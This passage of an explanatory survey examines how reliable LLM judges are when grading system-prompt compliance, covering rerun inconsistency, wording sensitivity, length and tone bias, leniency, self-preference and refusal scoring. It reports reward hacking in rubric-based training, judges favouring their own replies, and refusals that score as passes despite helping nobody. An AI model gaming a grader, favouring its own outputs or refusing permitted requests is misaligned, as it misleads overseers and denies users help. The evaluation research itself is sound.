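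Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, mostly asking which of two responses was better. Verdicts flipped at rates ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. Ayyagari suspects this happens because cloud services process many users' requests together, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, but the experiments didn't test this.

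Recent judges are fairly consistent on questions closer to rubric items. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times, in each of 774 cases, whether an agent had admitted to leaving work unfinished. A single verdict matched the most common one 97.7% of the time. In a similar test in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded yes-or-no items about computer code five times each. At least one verdict differed on 2 of 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9 of 100 written by Qwen3-32B. The difference may be because Claude's items were clearer, but the samples are small.

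The verdicts that change tend to be close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes Jev, a judge that returns the probability that a response meets a criterion. In five passes over one set of graded answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed, and all of those had an average probability between 40% and 60%. So a changed verdict is partly a sign that the judge has no strong basis for either answer.

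A judge's verdicts can change between runs while a benchmark's total barely moves. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0, with each verdict a win for one model or a tie. Rerunning the comparison changed the verdict on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Pass-or-fail verdicts would probably change less often, because this comparison allowed three outcomes and many pairs were nearly tied.

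A system-prompt benchmark can have a repeatable total score even when individual verdicts change between runs. If two runs disagree on 5% of constraints, and the disagreements are independent, a conversation with ten constraints gets the same ten verdicts only about 60% of the time. A developer using the verdicts to find the assistant's first mistake could look at a different reply after each run.

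### Three tests on the same constraints

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee et al., May 2026) applied all three kinds of test to the same 653 human-labeled constraints. The constraints come from 141 ordinary instructions instead of system prompts, but the judge makes the same decision. It receives the instruction, the response and the full list of constraints, and labels each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no".

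For the rerun test, each judge graded everything five times at temperature 1. Let $u_{ij}$ be 1 if the five labels for constraint $j$ of instruction $i$ are not all the same, and 0 if they are. With $m_i$ constraints in instruction $i$, the inconsistency rate is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{141}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} u_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{141} m_i}.$$

A constraint counts as inconsistent if even one of its five labels differs, so this rate would rise with more reruns. Lee and colleagues also report how often two given runs disagree, which doesn't depend on the number of reruns.

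For the other two tests, they set the temperature to 0 and compared each new label with the original. The prompt variants kept the text of every constraint but reordered the list, turned it into labeled fields, or moved the constraints ahead of the response. To vary the responses, they had a language model paraphrase sentences or rearrange paragraphs, and annotators kept only the 201 of 282 rewrites that left every label unchanged. Many of the rejected rewrites involved tightly constrained output, such as a floor plan drawn in text symbols, so the test provides little evidence about judging such responses.

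The table shows eight of the eleven configurations, plus an imaginary judge that always answers "yes". The last four columns give the share of labels that changed.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Any of five reruns | Between two reruns | New prompt layout | Rewritten response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
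| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

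When judges were run five times on the same response, their labels changed at least once on 2.9% to 35.4% of constraints, depending on the judge. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting a response generally causes less inconsistency than rerunning the judge. But their rerun test counts a change in any of five runs, while their rewrite test compares only two verdicts. When both tests compare two verdicts, rewriting changed more labels than rerunning for six of the eleven configurations. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the reruns used a higher temperature. Nobody reran the judges at temperature 0, so some of the changes after a rewrite may be ordinary rerun noise.

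Changing the prompt layout didn't consistently make judges worse. When it changed whether a label was correct, the label went from right to wrong in roughly 40% to 60% of cases for most judges. The change also led Llama to produce some outputs that a program couldn't read. Counting those as inconsistent raises its inconsistency rate from 10.5% to 27.6%.

Judges were most sensitive to layout and rewriting when a constraint required checking claims against supplied facts. Most judges changed their labels most often on instructions with only two constraints, perhaps because longer lists break the task into clearer parts.

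Turning on a model's reasoning mode raised macro-F1 for all four judges tested both ways, but it made three of them less repeatable. Haiku's inconsistency across reruns rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. Yorke found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1, where reruns changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes when the judge reasoned first and 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. But the label-only prompt also dropped other instructions, and the judge was more repeatable partly because it called more ties (on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%).

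### How "yes" to everything scores 0.850

The imaginary judge in the table always gives the same verdict and is more accurate than eight of the eleven real configurations. It gets 555 labels right, about five fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate real judge. Gemini catches violations but also mislabels some constraints that the response satisfied, and accuracy counts each of those errors the same as a missed violation.

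Macro-F1 shows the difference because it scores each label separately. The F1 score for a label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{\text{number the judge gave} + \text{number in the gold labels}},$$

where TP is the number of times both used that label for the same constraint. If a judge answered "no" 60 times and matched 40 of the 65 gold "no" labels, its F1 for "no" would be 80/125, or 0.64. Macro-F1 is the plain average over "yes", "partial" and "no". The imaginary judge gets 0.92 for "yes" and 0 for the other two, which averages to 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the highest macro-F1, 0.637, even though its accuracy is below 0.850.

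All of the judges did worst on "partial". Most of them labeled partial compliance "yes" more often than "partial". In a benchmark where partial compliance should fail, those "yes" verdicts would be false passes, even if a judge gave the same verdict every time.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a third of it depends on only 33 "partial" labels, and annotators can reasonably disagree about some of them. If a judge uses "partial" about 30 times, one more correct use raises its macro-F1 by about 0.01. About two more correct uses would therefore account for the gap between Sonnet (0.637) and GPT-5.2 with reasoning (0.616). We can use the scores to distinguish Sonnet from Llama, but not reliably from the judges with the closest scores.

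### The same verdict for different reasons

In *The Stability Trap* (January 2026), Shergadwala tested whether judges also repeat the reasons for their verdicts. The study simulated two human-resources applications, one for writing performance reviews and one for career vision statements. Four models wrote 320 texts from 80 invented employee profiles, and the same four models then answered yes-or-no questions about every text. Each judge graded each text 90 times at temperature 0 and justified each answer in writing.

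The judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time on average. They were slightly more consistent about tone and style than about rules with a verifiable answer. The main exception was the smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, and its agreement with itself fell to 88.6% on one question that combined several requirements.

To compare the justifications, Shergadwala first extracted the part that mattered for each question. For a word limit, this was the number of words that the judge claimed to have counted. For a required phrase, it was the quoted text, and for tone it was the main assertion without filler words. A small language model converted these extracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a clustering program grouped the ones that were nearly identical. It was strict enough to separate "155" from "156". If the largest group contains $C$ of $N$ justifications,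 the reasoning stability is

$$R = 100 \times \frac{C}{N}.$$

For the word limits, the most common word count appeared in an average of only 19% of runs for the performance reviews (about 17 of 90) and 30% for the career statements. A judge might write that a text had 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, but still answer both times that it was under the limit of 200.

Whether a judge's verdict on a word limit is correct depends mostly on how far the text is from the limit. Response A has 35 words, and the kettle shop's limit is 80. A judge that counts 31, 38 and 42 words in three runs miscounts each time but correctly finds that the response is within the limit. If it counts 74, 77 and 79 words in an 84-word reply, it wrongly passes the reply all three times. Shergadwala calls this a "trapped judge". If the verdict changed between runs, someone would have a reason to check it, but here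 they would notice a problem only by comparing the counts. Counting the words with code would avoid this problem.

The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong. Low reasoning stability is also a clearer sign of error on some questions than on others. When judges had to decide whether a career statement felt action-oriented, their justifications matched only 35% of the time, partly because they cited different words, such as "transform" or "lead", which can both be good evidence. But if judges give different word counts for the same text, at least one count must be wrong.

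The measure also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, the largest group can't be smaller than 20%. The reviews' word limit scored 33% with five runs and 19% with 90. But the number of runs doesn't explain the low result for word counts, because over the same 90 runs the judges' justifications matched more than 90% of the time when they counted skills or project examples, which they could quote from the text.

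A judge sometimes repeats its verdict because the verdict depends too little on the question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations. A language model rewrote each rubric item to reverse its meaning, while the responses stayed the same, so the judge's verdicts should have reversed. They reversed for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% of those from another. This judge could still have appeared highly consistent in a test that only reran the original questions.

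### Changing the words of the question

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of a judge's prompt affects its verdicts, after removing ordinary rerun noise. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks: whether a statement is true, how coherent a summary is on a scale from 1 to 5, which of two passages is more relevant, and which of two responses is better. Each item came with two versions of the question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

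Each judge answered both versions, then answered them again. If $S$ is the share of items on which its verdicts matched across the two wordings, and $R$ is the share on which they matched when the wording stayed the same, the effect of rewording is

$$\Delta = S - R.$$

On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence scale from five levels to two, "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. A five-level scale has more boundaries for a verdict to cross. After allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, the researchers could establish that the loss exceeded their two-point threshold only for coherence and factual accuracy.

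None of the tasks involves a system prompt. The true-or-false task is the closest to a yes-or-no rubric item, so its 5.7-point loss is a better guide than the 18.1-point loss. The loss on that task ranged from about one point to 14, depending on the judge. None of the judges was an OpenAI model, although many system-prompt benchmarks use OpenAI models as judges.

An inconsistent judge can appear to handle rewording well. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence score every time when the wording stayed the same, but only 66.8% of the time when it changed, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%. DeepSeek was less consistent in both cases, but it had less agreement to lose, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the loss for any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

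The judge's consistency also depended on how the researchers sent it items. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its coherence scores when they sent each item directly to the model, but 68.4% when an agent program sent the items in batches of 50. Results from validating a judge one item at a time may therefore not hold for batches.

Rewording the judge's question to test its consistency also fails if the two versions aren't equivalent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one prompt asked whether a response contained factual errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate. A judge that answered both correctly had to give opposite answers, which the program counted as inconsistent. The same would happen with "Does the reply obey the topic rule?" and "Does the reply break the topic rule?"

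### Changing the words of the response

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organization RAND that generates reliability tests for any LLM judge. The software can paraphrase a response, change its length (which may also trigger the judge's preference for long or short answers), or change its layout by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. It can also rewrite a response so that the correct verdict is reversed, which would expose a judge that ignores the content of the response.

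They tried four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on student essays from PERSUADE, which get a score from 1 to 6, and on responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, which mostly get a yes-or-no verdict. These are the average scores:

| What changed | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated input) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, in three ways | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
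| Wording (paraphrase) | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Meaning, to reverse the correct verdict | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

No judge did well on everything. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes lower scores more than wording changes do. The table supports this for HarmBench, but not for FORTRESS, where paraphrasing lowered scores much more. On PERSUADE, the judges scored even lower on repeated, unedited essays than on paraphrased ones, so their low scores after layout changes can't be due to layout alone.

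The scores are also hard to interpret as rates of consistency, because Dev and colleagues define a score as the share of verdicts that match an expected label. A judge that repeated a wrong verdict would score badly. Most tests used only ten samples, so a single verdict could change a judge's score by ten percentage points. The software is useful for checking a particular judge on a particular benchmark, but these first tests are too small to rank judges or types of change.

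### Which individual verdicts to doubt

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents a risk score to help developers who can't check every verdict find the ones likely to be wrong, without using gold labels. The score applies to panels of judges that choose the better or correct answer of two by majority vote. Agreement within a panel, like agreement between reruns, doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct, since models with similar training can make the same mistake.

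For each item, the method first collects the probability that each judge assigns to its answer. On some benchmarks it does this again with the two answers in reverse order or with a differently worded criterion. A statistical model then predicts each judge's preference from the preferences of the others. Three signs raise the risk. The panel's predicted preference may be close to 50–50, a judge's own confidence may clash with the prediction, or the preferences may be sensitive to the order of the answers or the wording of the criterion. Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk score combines them:

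$$\text{risk} = 1 - \sqrt[3]{(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)}.$$

Here $z_U$ stands for uncertainty, $z_C$ for the clash and $z_S$ for sensitivity. One very high percentile is enough to produce a high risk score. In one example, all the judges chose the same wrong answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to answer order, and the item got a risk score of 0.967.

Across five benchmarks, the panels were wrong on an average of about 27% of items. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, they were wrong on 14.7%, compared with 17.4% using the best of four simpler methods. Even when a right and a wrong verdict had exactly the same pattern of votes, the wrong one had the higher risk score 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

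The results were weaker on LLMBar, the benchmark most like system-prompt grading because it tests whether judges can tell which of two responses follows an instruction. The panel of five open models was wrong on 37% of LLMBar items, and on 24% of the half with the lowest risk scores. When the panel's average confidence was at least 80%, the risk score distinguished right from wrong verdicts barely better than chance. These figures are rough because each test on LLMBar used only 83 items, but they show that a response with a low risk score there still needs checking.

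## How length, style and authorship sway LLM judges

An LLM judge can be perfectly consistent and still be swayed by irrelevant features, such as a reply's length, its tone or the model that wrote it. This bias inflates some models' scores.

### Polished answers that ignore the instruction

Researchers first found this problem in judges that choose the better of two answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar to measure it. Each of LLMBar's 419 items pairs an answer that follows an instruction with one that doesn't. In the 319 "adversarial" items, the wrong answer often looks better. The most common way to make these items was to find two similar instructions, have a weak model answer the first, and use a better-written answer to the second as the wrong answer. If the first instruction asked for three uses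 for a kettle, for example, the wrong answer might be an elegant explanation of how kettles work. The team discarded candidate items that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand.

Pairs of team members who hadn't curated the items agreed on 94% of a sample of 80. GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, chose the correct answer on 93.5% of the 100 "natural" items, drawn from existing datasets. On the adversarial items, its accuracy fell to 73.1%, and Llama 2 70B scored 32.6%, choosing the wrong answer about two times in three.

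Adding a few rules to the prompt, including one to prioritize following the instruction over other qualities, raised GPT-4's accuracy to 80.8%. Also asking it to reason in writing lowered that to 76.6%, and Zeng and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often favored surface polish. But Pan and colleagues found that written reasoning made judges more accurate on yes-or-no rubric items. A narrow question probably gives the judge less reason to discuss anything but the rule.

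In a smaller test that comes closer to grading constraints, Zeng and colleagues added a constraint on wording that the weak model's answer happened to satisfy and the polished answer didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. Even with the extra rules in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 46.6%, which could come from guessing. Google's PaLM 2 scored 19.1%, so it chose the polished answer that broke the constraint about four times out of five.

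Later judges are more accurate, but their accuracy still depends on the prompt. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 38 models on the same items with a short prompt from LLMBar. On the adversarial items, GPT-4o reached 84.5% and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached 88.6%. With the longer judging prompts from three popular benchmarks, GPT-4o's accuracy on those items fell to between 70.2% and 78.8%. The same three prompts did better than the short one on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers labeled by experts who agreed with each other less often. A prompt that works well for picking the better chatbot answer can therefore be a poor choice for checking whether an answer followed its instructions.

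### What padding and tone do to newer judges

LLMBar's wrong answers differ from the right ones in content, style and often length, so its results don't show which of these misled the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes 50 pairs meant to isolate length, in which one answer expands on the other without adding facts. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favored the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44. They also chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so content affected their choices too.

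In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff got different results with newer judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They used 500 math and science questions, each with two answers that reach the right result, one explained more clearly than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer or the other with redundant sentences. For 150 of the questions, it also rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The researchers told the judges to ignore length. The table shows how often each judge chose the clearer answer.

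| Judge | Original answers | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Better answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 18% |

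GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding, whether it was in the better or the worse answer. The five judges from 2026 penalized padding, which lowered their accuracy only when the better answer was padded.

This may not be a bias. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a judge that switched to the other one may have been right. Lukassen and colleagues raise the same objection to their test of tone. The test that padded the worse answer could have missed a mild preference for length, because the newer judges began with an accuracy of at least 94% and such a preference would rarely have changed their verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, the two versions had the same content, so length could decide between them. Newer judges seem to recognize obvious padding, but they may still use length to break ties.

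The effect of tone is especially concerning for system prompts because developers often specify a tone. Even rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful changed 44% of the median 2026 judge's verdicts. If the kettle shop told its assistant to be cheerful, and the judge marked a reply down for cheerfulness when checking the topic rule, the assistant would lose points for following the tone instruction.

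### One reply and one question

The bias may be weaker when judging system-prompt adherence, because the judge usually checks one reply against one constraint instead of comparing two replies. Some constraints also leave little room for taste, such as whether a reply contains the word "cheap". But a judge asked whether a reply is courteous could easily reward polished writing.

The evidence on this is thin, and Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each LLMBar answer separately from 0 to 9 and checked which answer scored higher. GPT-4 was right on 74.0% of the adversarial items, almost the same as when it compared the answers directly, so scoring them separately didn't stop polish from swaying it. But this result may not apply to verdicts on a single rule, which are much less vague than scores for overall quality.

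Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no preference for length in a narrower task, grading exam answers. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions and then graded all the answers criterion by criterion. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but Lin compared results across writers and concluded that a preference for length was not the reason. This is encouraging, but the judges had an official answer for 16 of the 24 questions, while a judge checking the shop's topic rule usually has no reference reply to compare with.

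Neither study tested whether padding a reply changes a judge's yes-or-no verdict when compliance stays the same. Lee and colleagues rewrote responses without changing the correct labels, but they paraphrased or rearranged the text instead of lengthening it.

The kettle shop could run such a test. Response B has 14 words, including the banned word "cheap". The shop could add 40 words about the kettle's color and guarantee, and the reply would still be under the word limit and still break the ban. If the judge passed padded replies that break the ban more often than short ones, by more than its results normally vary between reruns, length would be affecting its verdicts.

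That result could still mean either that the judge favors longer replies or that it overlooks the banned word in a longer text. A rule that requires something can distinguish the two. Suppose every reply must mention the guarantee, and the shop pads replies that do. After padding, a judge that favors length would fail fewer of these replies, while one that overlooks details would fail more.

### What length really changes

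Longer replies can also earn different verdicts because they differ in compliance. They have more room to include what a system prompt requires and more room to break a ban. Suppose each sentence of a reply has a 30% chance of mentioning the guarantee and a 2% chance of containing "cheap", independently of the others. With $n$ sentences,

$$P(\text{guarantee mentioned}) = 1-0.7^n, \qquad P(\text{no "cheap"}) = 0.98^n.$$

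| Sentences | Mentions the guarantee | Avoids "cheap" | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 96% | 49% |
| 6 | 88% | 89% | 78% |

A perfect grader would pass the six-sentence replies far more often, even though they break the ban nearly three times as often. If the prompt contained only the ban, the same grader would pass short replies more often. At 12 words a sentence, a seventh sentence would bring the reply to 84 words, over the word limit. How length relates to score therefore depends on the mix of rules, and a correlation between length and score isn't evidence of a biased judge.

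This pattern appears in training data too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Across 4,000 responses, longer ones satisfied more of the rubric items that required something to be present, but length made almost no difference for items that required something to be absent.

The arithmetic above would predict a decline on the second kind of item. The extra text may seldom have touched on anything forbidden, or the longer responses may have broken more bans and the grader missed them. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that a benchmark made mostly of requirements will reward long responses. Under a system prompt like the shop's, with a ban, a topic limit and a word limit, the assistant gains little by writing more.

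Researchers need gold labels to separate the judge's reaction from these real effects. With those labels, they can compare how often the judge passes long and short violations, and how often it fails long and short replies that comply. For the ban on "cheap", code can supply the labels with almost no effort.

### Passing when unsure

A judge may also tend to pass replies when it can't decide. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, an earlier paper with the same main title, call this leniency bias and estimate it with a simple model. In their model, the judge evaluates a response correctly with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it passes the response with probability $P_+$, whether or not the response is right.

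As before, let $t$ be the judge's catch rate for violations and $f$ its false-fail rate. Under this model, a violation gets through only when the judge is guessing and guesses "pass", so $1-t=(1-P_c)P_+$. Similarly, $f=(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$. Solving the two equations gives

$$P_c = t-f, \qquad P_+ = \frac{1-t}{1-t+f}.$$

$P_c$ equals Youden's J. $P_+$ is above 0.5 whenever the share of violations the judge passes is larger than the share of compliant responses it fails.

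Thakur and colleagues tested judges on short answers to 400 trivia questions, with reference answers to check against. Nine models answered each question, and human graders marked an average of 69.8% of the answers correct. The error rates and averages below are calculated from the published estimates and scores.

| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Average score given |
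|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | Under 1% | 79.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo was lenient by this definition but gave slightly lower scores than the humans did. If the true pass rate is $s$, the model predicts a measured rate of

$$P_c\,s + (1-P_c)\,P_+,$$

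which always lies between $s$ and $P_+$. A lenient judge therefore raises the score of a model whose true pass rate is below $P_+$ and lowers the score of one above it. With GPT-4 Turbo's estimates, a chatbot that satisfied 50% of its constraints would score 52.5%, and one that satisfied 95% would score only 91.6%. Most of the second chatbot's replies comply, so even a small rate of false fails outweighs the violations that get through.

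These estimates show which way a judge's errors lean, but not that the judge was unsure when it made them, because any pair of error rates from a judge that does better than chance can be converted into a $P_c$ and a $P_+$. For a few of the weaker judges, the published estimates also don't reproduce the scores those judges gave.

Other results fit the idea of uncertainty better. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B caught at least 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% and 23% of answers that were merely incomplete. Missing an incomplete answer is the same error as giving full credit for partial compliance. Lin also found that scores rose by 1.6 points out of 100 when judges weren't given the grading criteria, and by 7.4 points when they had neither the criteria nor the official answer. Lin didn't test judges that had the criteria but not the official answer, which would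 have been closer to grading compliance with a system prompt.

### Judges that grade their own replies

Judges may also favor replies they wrote themselves. A judge that passes most of its own replies isn't necessarily biased, because the replies may be good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using constraints from *IFEval*, which code can check. They turned each constraint into a yes-or-no question and had 12 models reply to the prompts, then judge all the replies.

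Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of model $G$'s violations that judge $J$ wrongly passes, and let $S$ be the set of models from other families. The self-preference ratio is

$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G\in S}O(J,G)}.$$

A judge that passes 39% of its own family's violations and 30% of other families' has a ratio of 1.3, and a ratio of 1 means a judge is equally lenient toward both. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals for *IFEval*. The last column comes from LiveCodeBench, where judges decided whether a program would pass a particular test.

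| Judge | Accuracy on *IFEval* | Ratio on *IFEval* | Ratio on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 89% | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 |

On *IFEval*, the bias was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B. But 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1. If the judges were independent and each equally likely to fall above or below 1, at least 11 would fall above it only about once in 300 tries. They aren't fully independent, though, since several belong to the same family. GPT-5's interval is wide because it breaks so few of these constraints that there is little data. The evidence therefore supports a small average bias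 on simple, checkable rules, but doesn't establish its size for any of the strongest judges.

GPT-5 was 97% accurate on code and rarely passed other models' failures, so its ratio of 20 there has a small denominator and is less alarming than it looks. Pombal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's errors were simply harder to spot. Among responses of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and zero in the easiest.

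A model that misinterprets a problem when writing code may well repeat the mistake when judging that code. The same could happen with the kettle shop's topic rule. A model that interprets the rule as allowing advice about tea would give such advice and then pass it when judging. It could favor its own responses this way without recognizing them as its own, although Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to recognize its own writing.

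Hiding which model wrote each answer probably wouldn't help much. Lukassen and colleagues labeled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model and the better one with the name of an older, weaker model. For the 2026 judges, these labels changed only 1 to 6 more verdicts per 100 than a rerun would.

Vague criteria leave more room for self-preference. Pombal and colleagues repeated their test on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with human-written rubric items, using a panel of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself about four points more out of 100 than its general strictness would predict. The bias was stronger on items about communication than on items about following instructions. For the shop, self-preference would therefore be a bigger worry when grading the courtesy rule than when grading the ban on "cheap".

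The format of the judge's task also affects self-preference. On *IFEval*, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two responses than when they answered questions about one. It was slightly stronger when they graded one item at a time than when they graded the whole list. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Lin found that judges didn't favor their own model family, but tested only two families, and the judges mostly had official answers to check against.

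System-prompt benchmarks sometimes have a model grade itself, as *SysBench* does with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o truly broke 15% of its constraints and, as a judge, passed 39% of its own violations but only 30% of other models' violations, self-preference would add about 1.4 percentage points to its score. For a model that broke only 3% of its constraints, the same bias would add less than 0.3 points, because there would be fewer violations to wrongly pass.

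## How refusals and empty answers are scored

A refusal satisfies every rule that forbids something, so even a grader with no preference for length, style or its own writing can produce a misleading score. If the model replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the grader is correct to pass it under such a rule, even though the customer received no help.

The way a benchmark scores refusals can reverse the ranking of two models, even when their responses stay the same and every verdict is correct. Suppose a benchmark has 100 conflict cases, each testing one ban. Model A gives a useful, permitted answer in 70 cases and breaks the ban in 30. Model B refuses in 90 cases and breaks the ban in 10. If a model only has to avoid violations, A scores 70% and B scores 90%. If it also has to give a useful answer, A still scores 70% but B scores 0%.

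The score that matters depends on what the ban is for. If the ban protects a password, the developer would choose model B, because 30 leaks are much worse than 90 unhelpful replies. The kettle shop would probably choose model A, because using the word "cheap" 30 times would hurt the shop less than turning away 90 customers.

### When refusing is the right response

Guo and colleagues define correct behavior under conflicting instructions in a way that settles many of these cases. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses. Starting with the highest-priority role, let $C_i$ be the set of responses that follow the instructions of role $i$. Then

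$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if at least one response is in both sets,}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A user's instruction counts only if some response can follow it without breaking a higher-priority instruction. If a shop's system prompt forbids the word "cheap", a customer who asks "Is your kettle cheap, yes or no?" can still be told "Yes, at £18 it's our lowest-priced model," so a refusal is wrong. But if the customer demands a slogan containing the word "cheap", no reply can satisfy both the shop and the customer, so the customer's instruction doesn't count and a refusal is acceptable. A refusal is also acceptable when a system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it.

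Under this definition, each instruction applies in full or not at all. Once the slogan request no longer applies, a refusal is as correct as a slogan that avoids the word, though the customer would probably prefer the slogan. A benchmark could require the closest permitted answer, but someone would have to decide what that answer is for every test.

Developers can remove doubt about whether a refusal is correct by scripting it in the system prompt. If a shop's prompt tells the assistant to answer questions about rivals with "I can only help with our own range", the assistant obeys by refusing. Refusing is clearly wrong in a control case, such as a question about which kettle suits a small kitchen, because nothing in the prompt prevents an answer.

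### How IH-Benchmark scores refusals

McCauley and colleagues don't require a useful answer in every conflict case. They test whether a model followed the higher-priority instruction, and requiring it to fully complete the task would count ordinary mistakes as disobedience. A refusal can therefore satisfy a prohibition, so model B would score 90%.

A refusal fails if the test requires an action or specific content. If a shop's system prompt requires every reply to mention the guarantee, "I can't help with that" breaks the rule. In some tests, a tool's output contains an instruction to refuse the user's task, and a model that refuses has followed the wrong instruction.

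Refusals account for most of the passes in the benchmark's tests of forbidden topics, where the user asks about something the system prompt rules out. The judge labeled 73.9% of these responses "refused" and another 16.9% "did not fulfill". Passing both groups is reasonable if the whole request is off limits, but less so if the user also asked for something the model could have provided.

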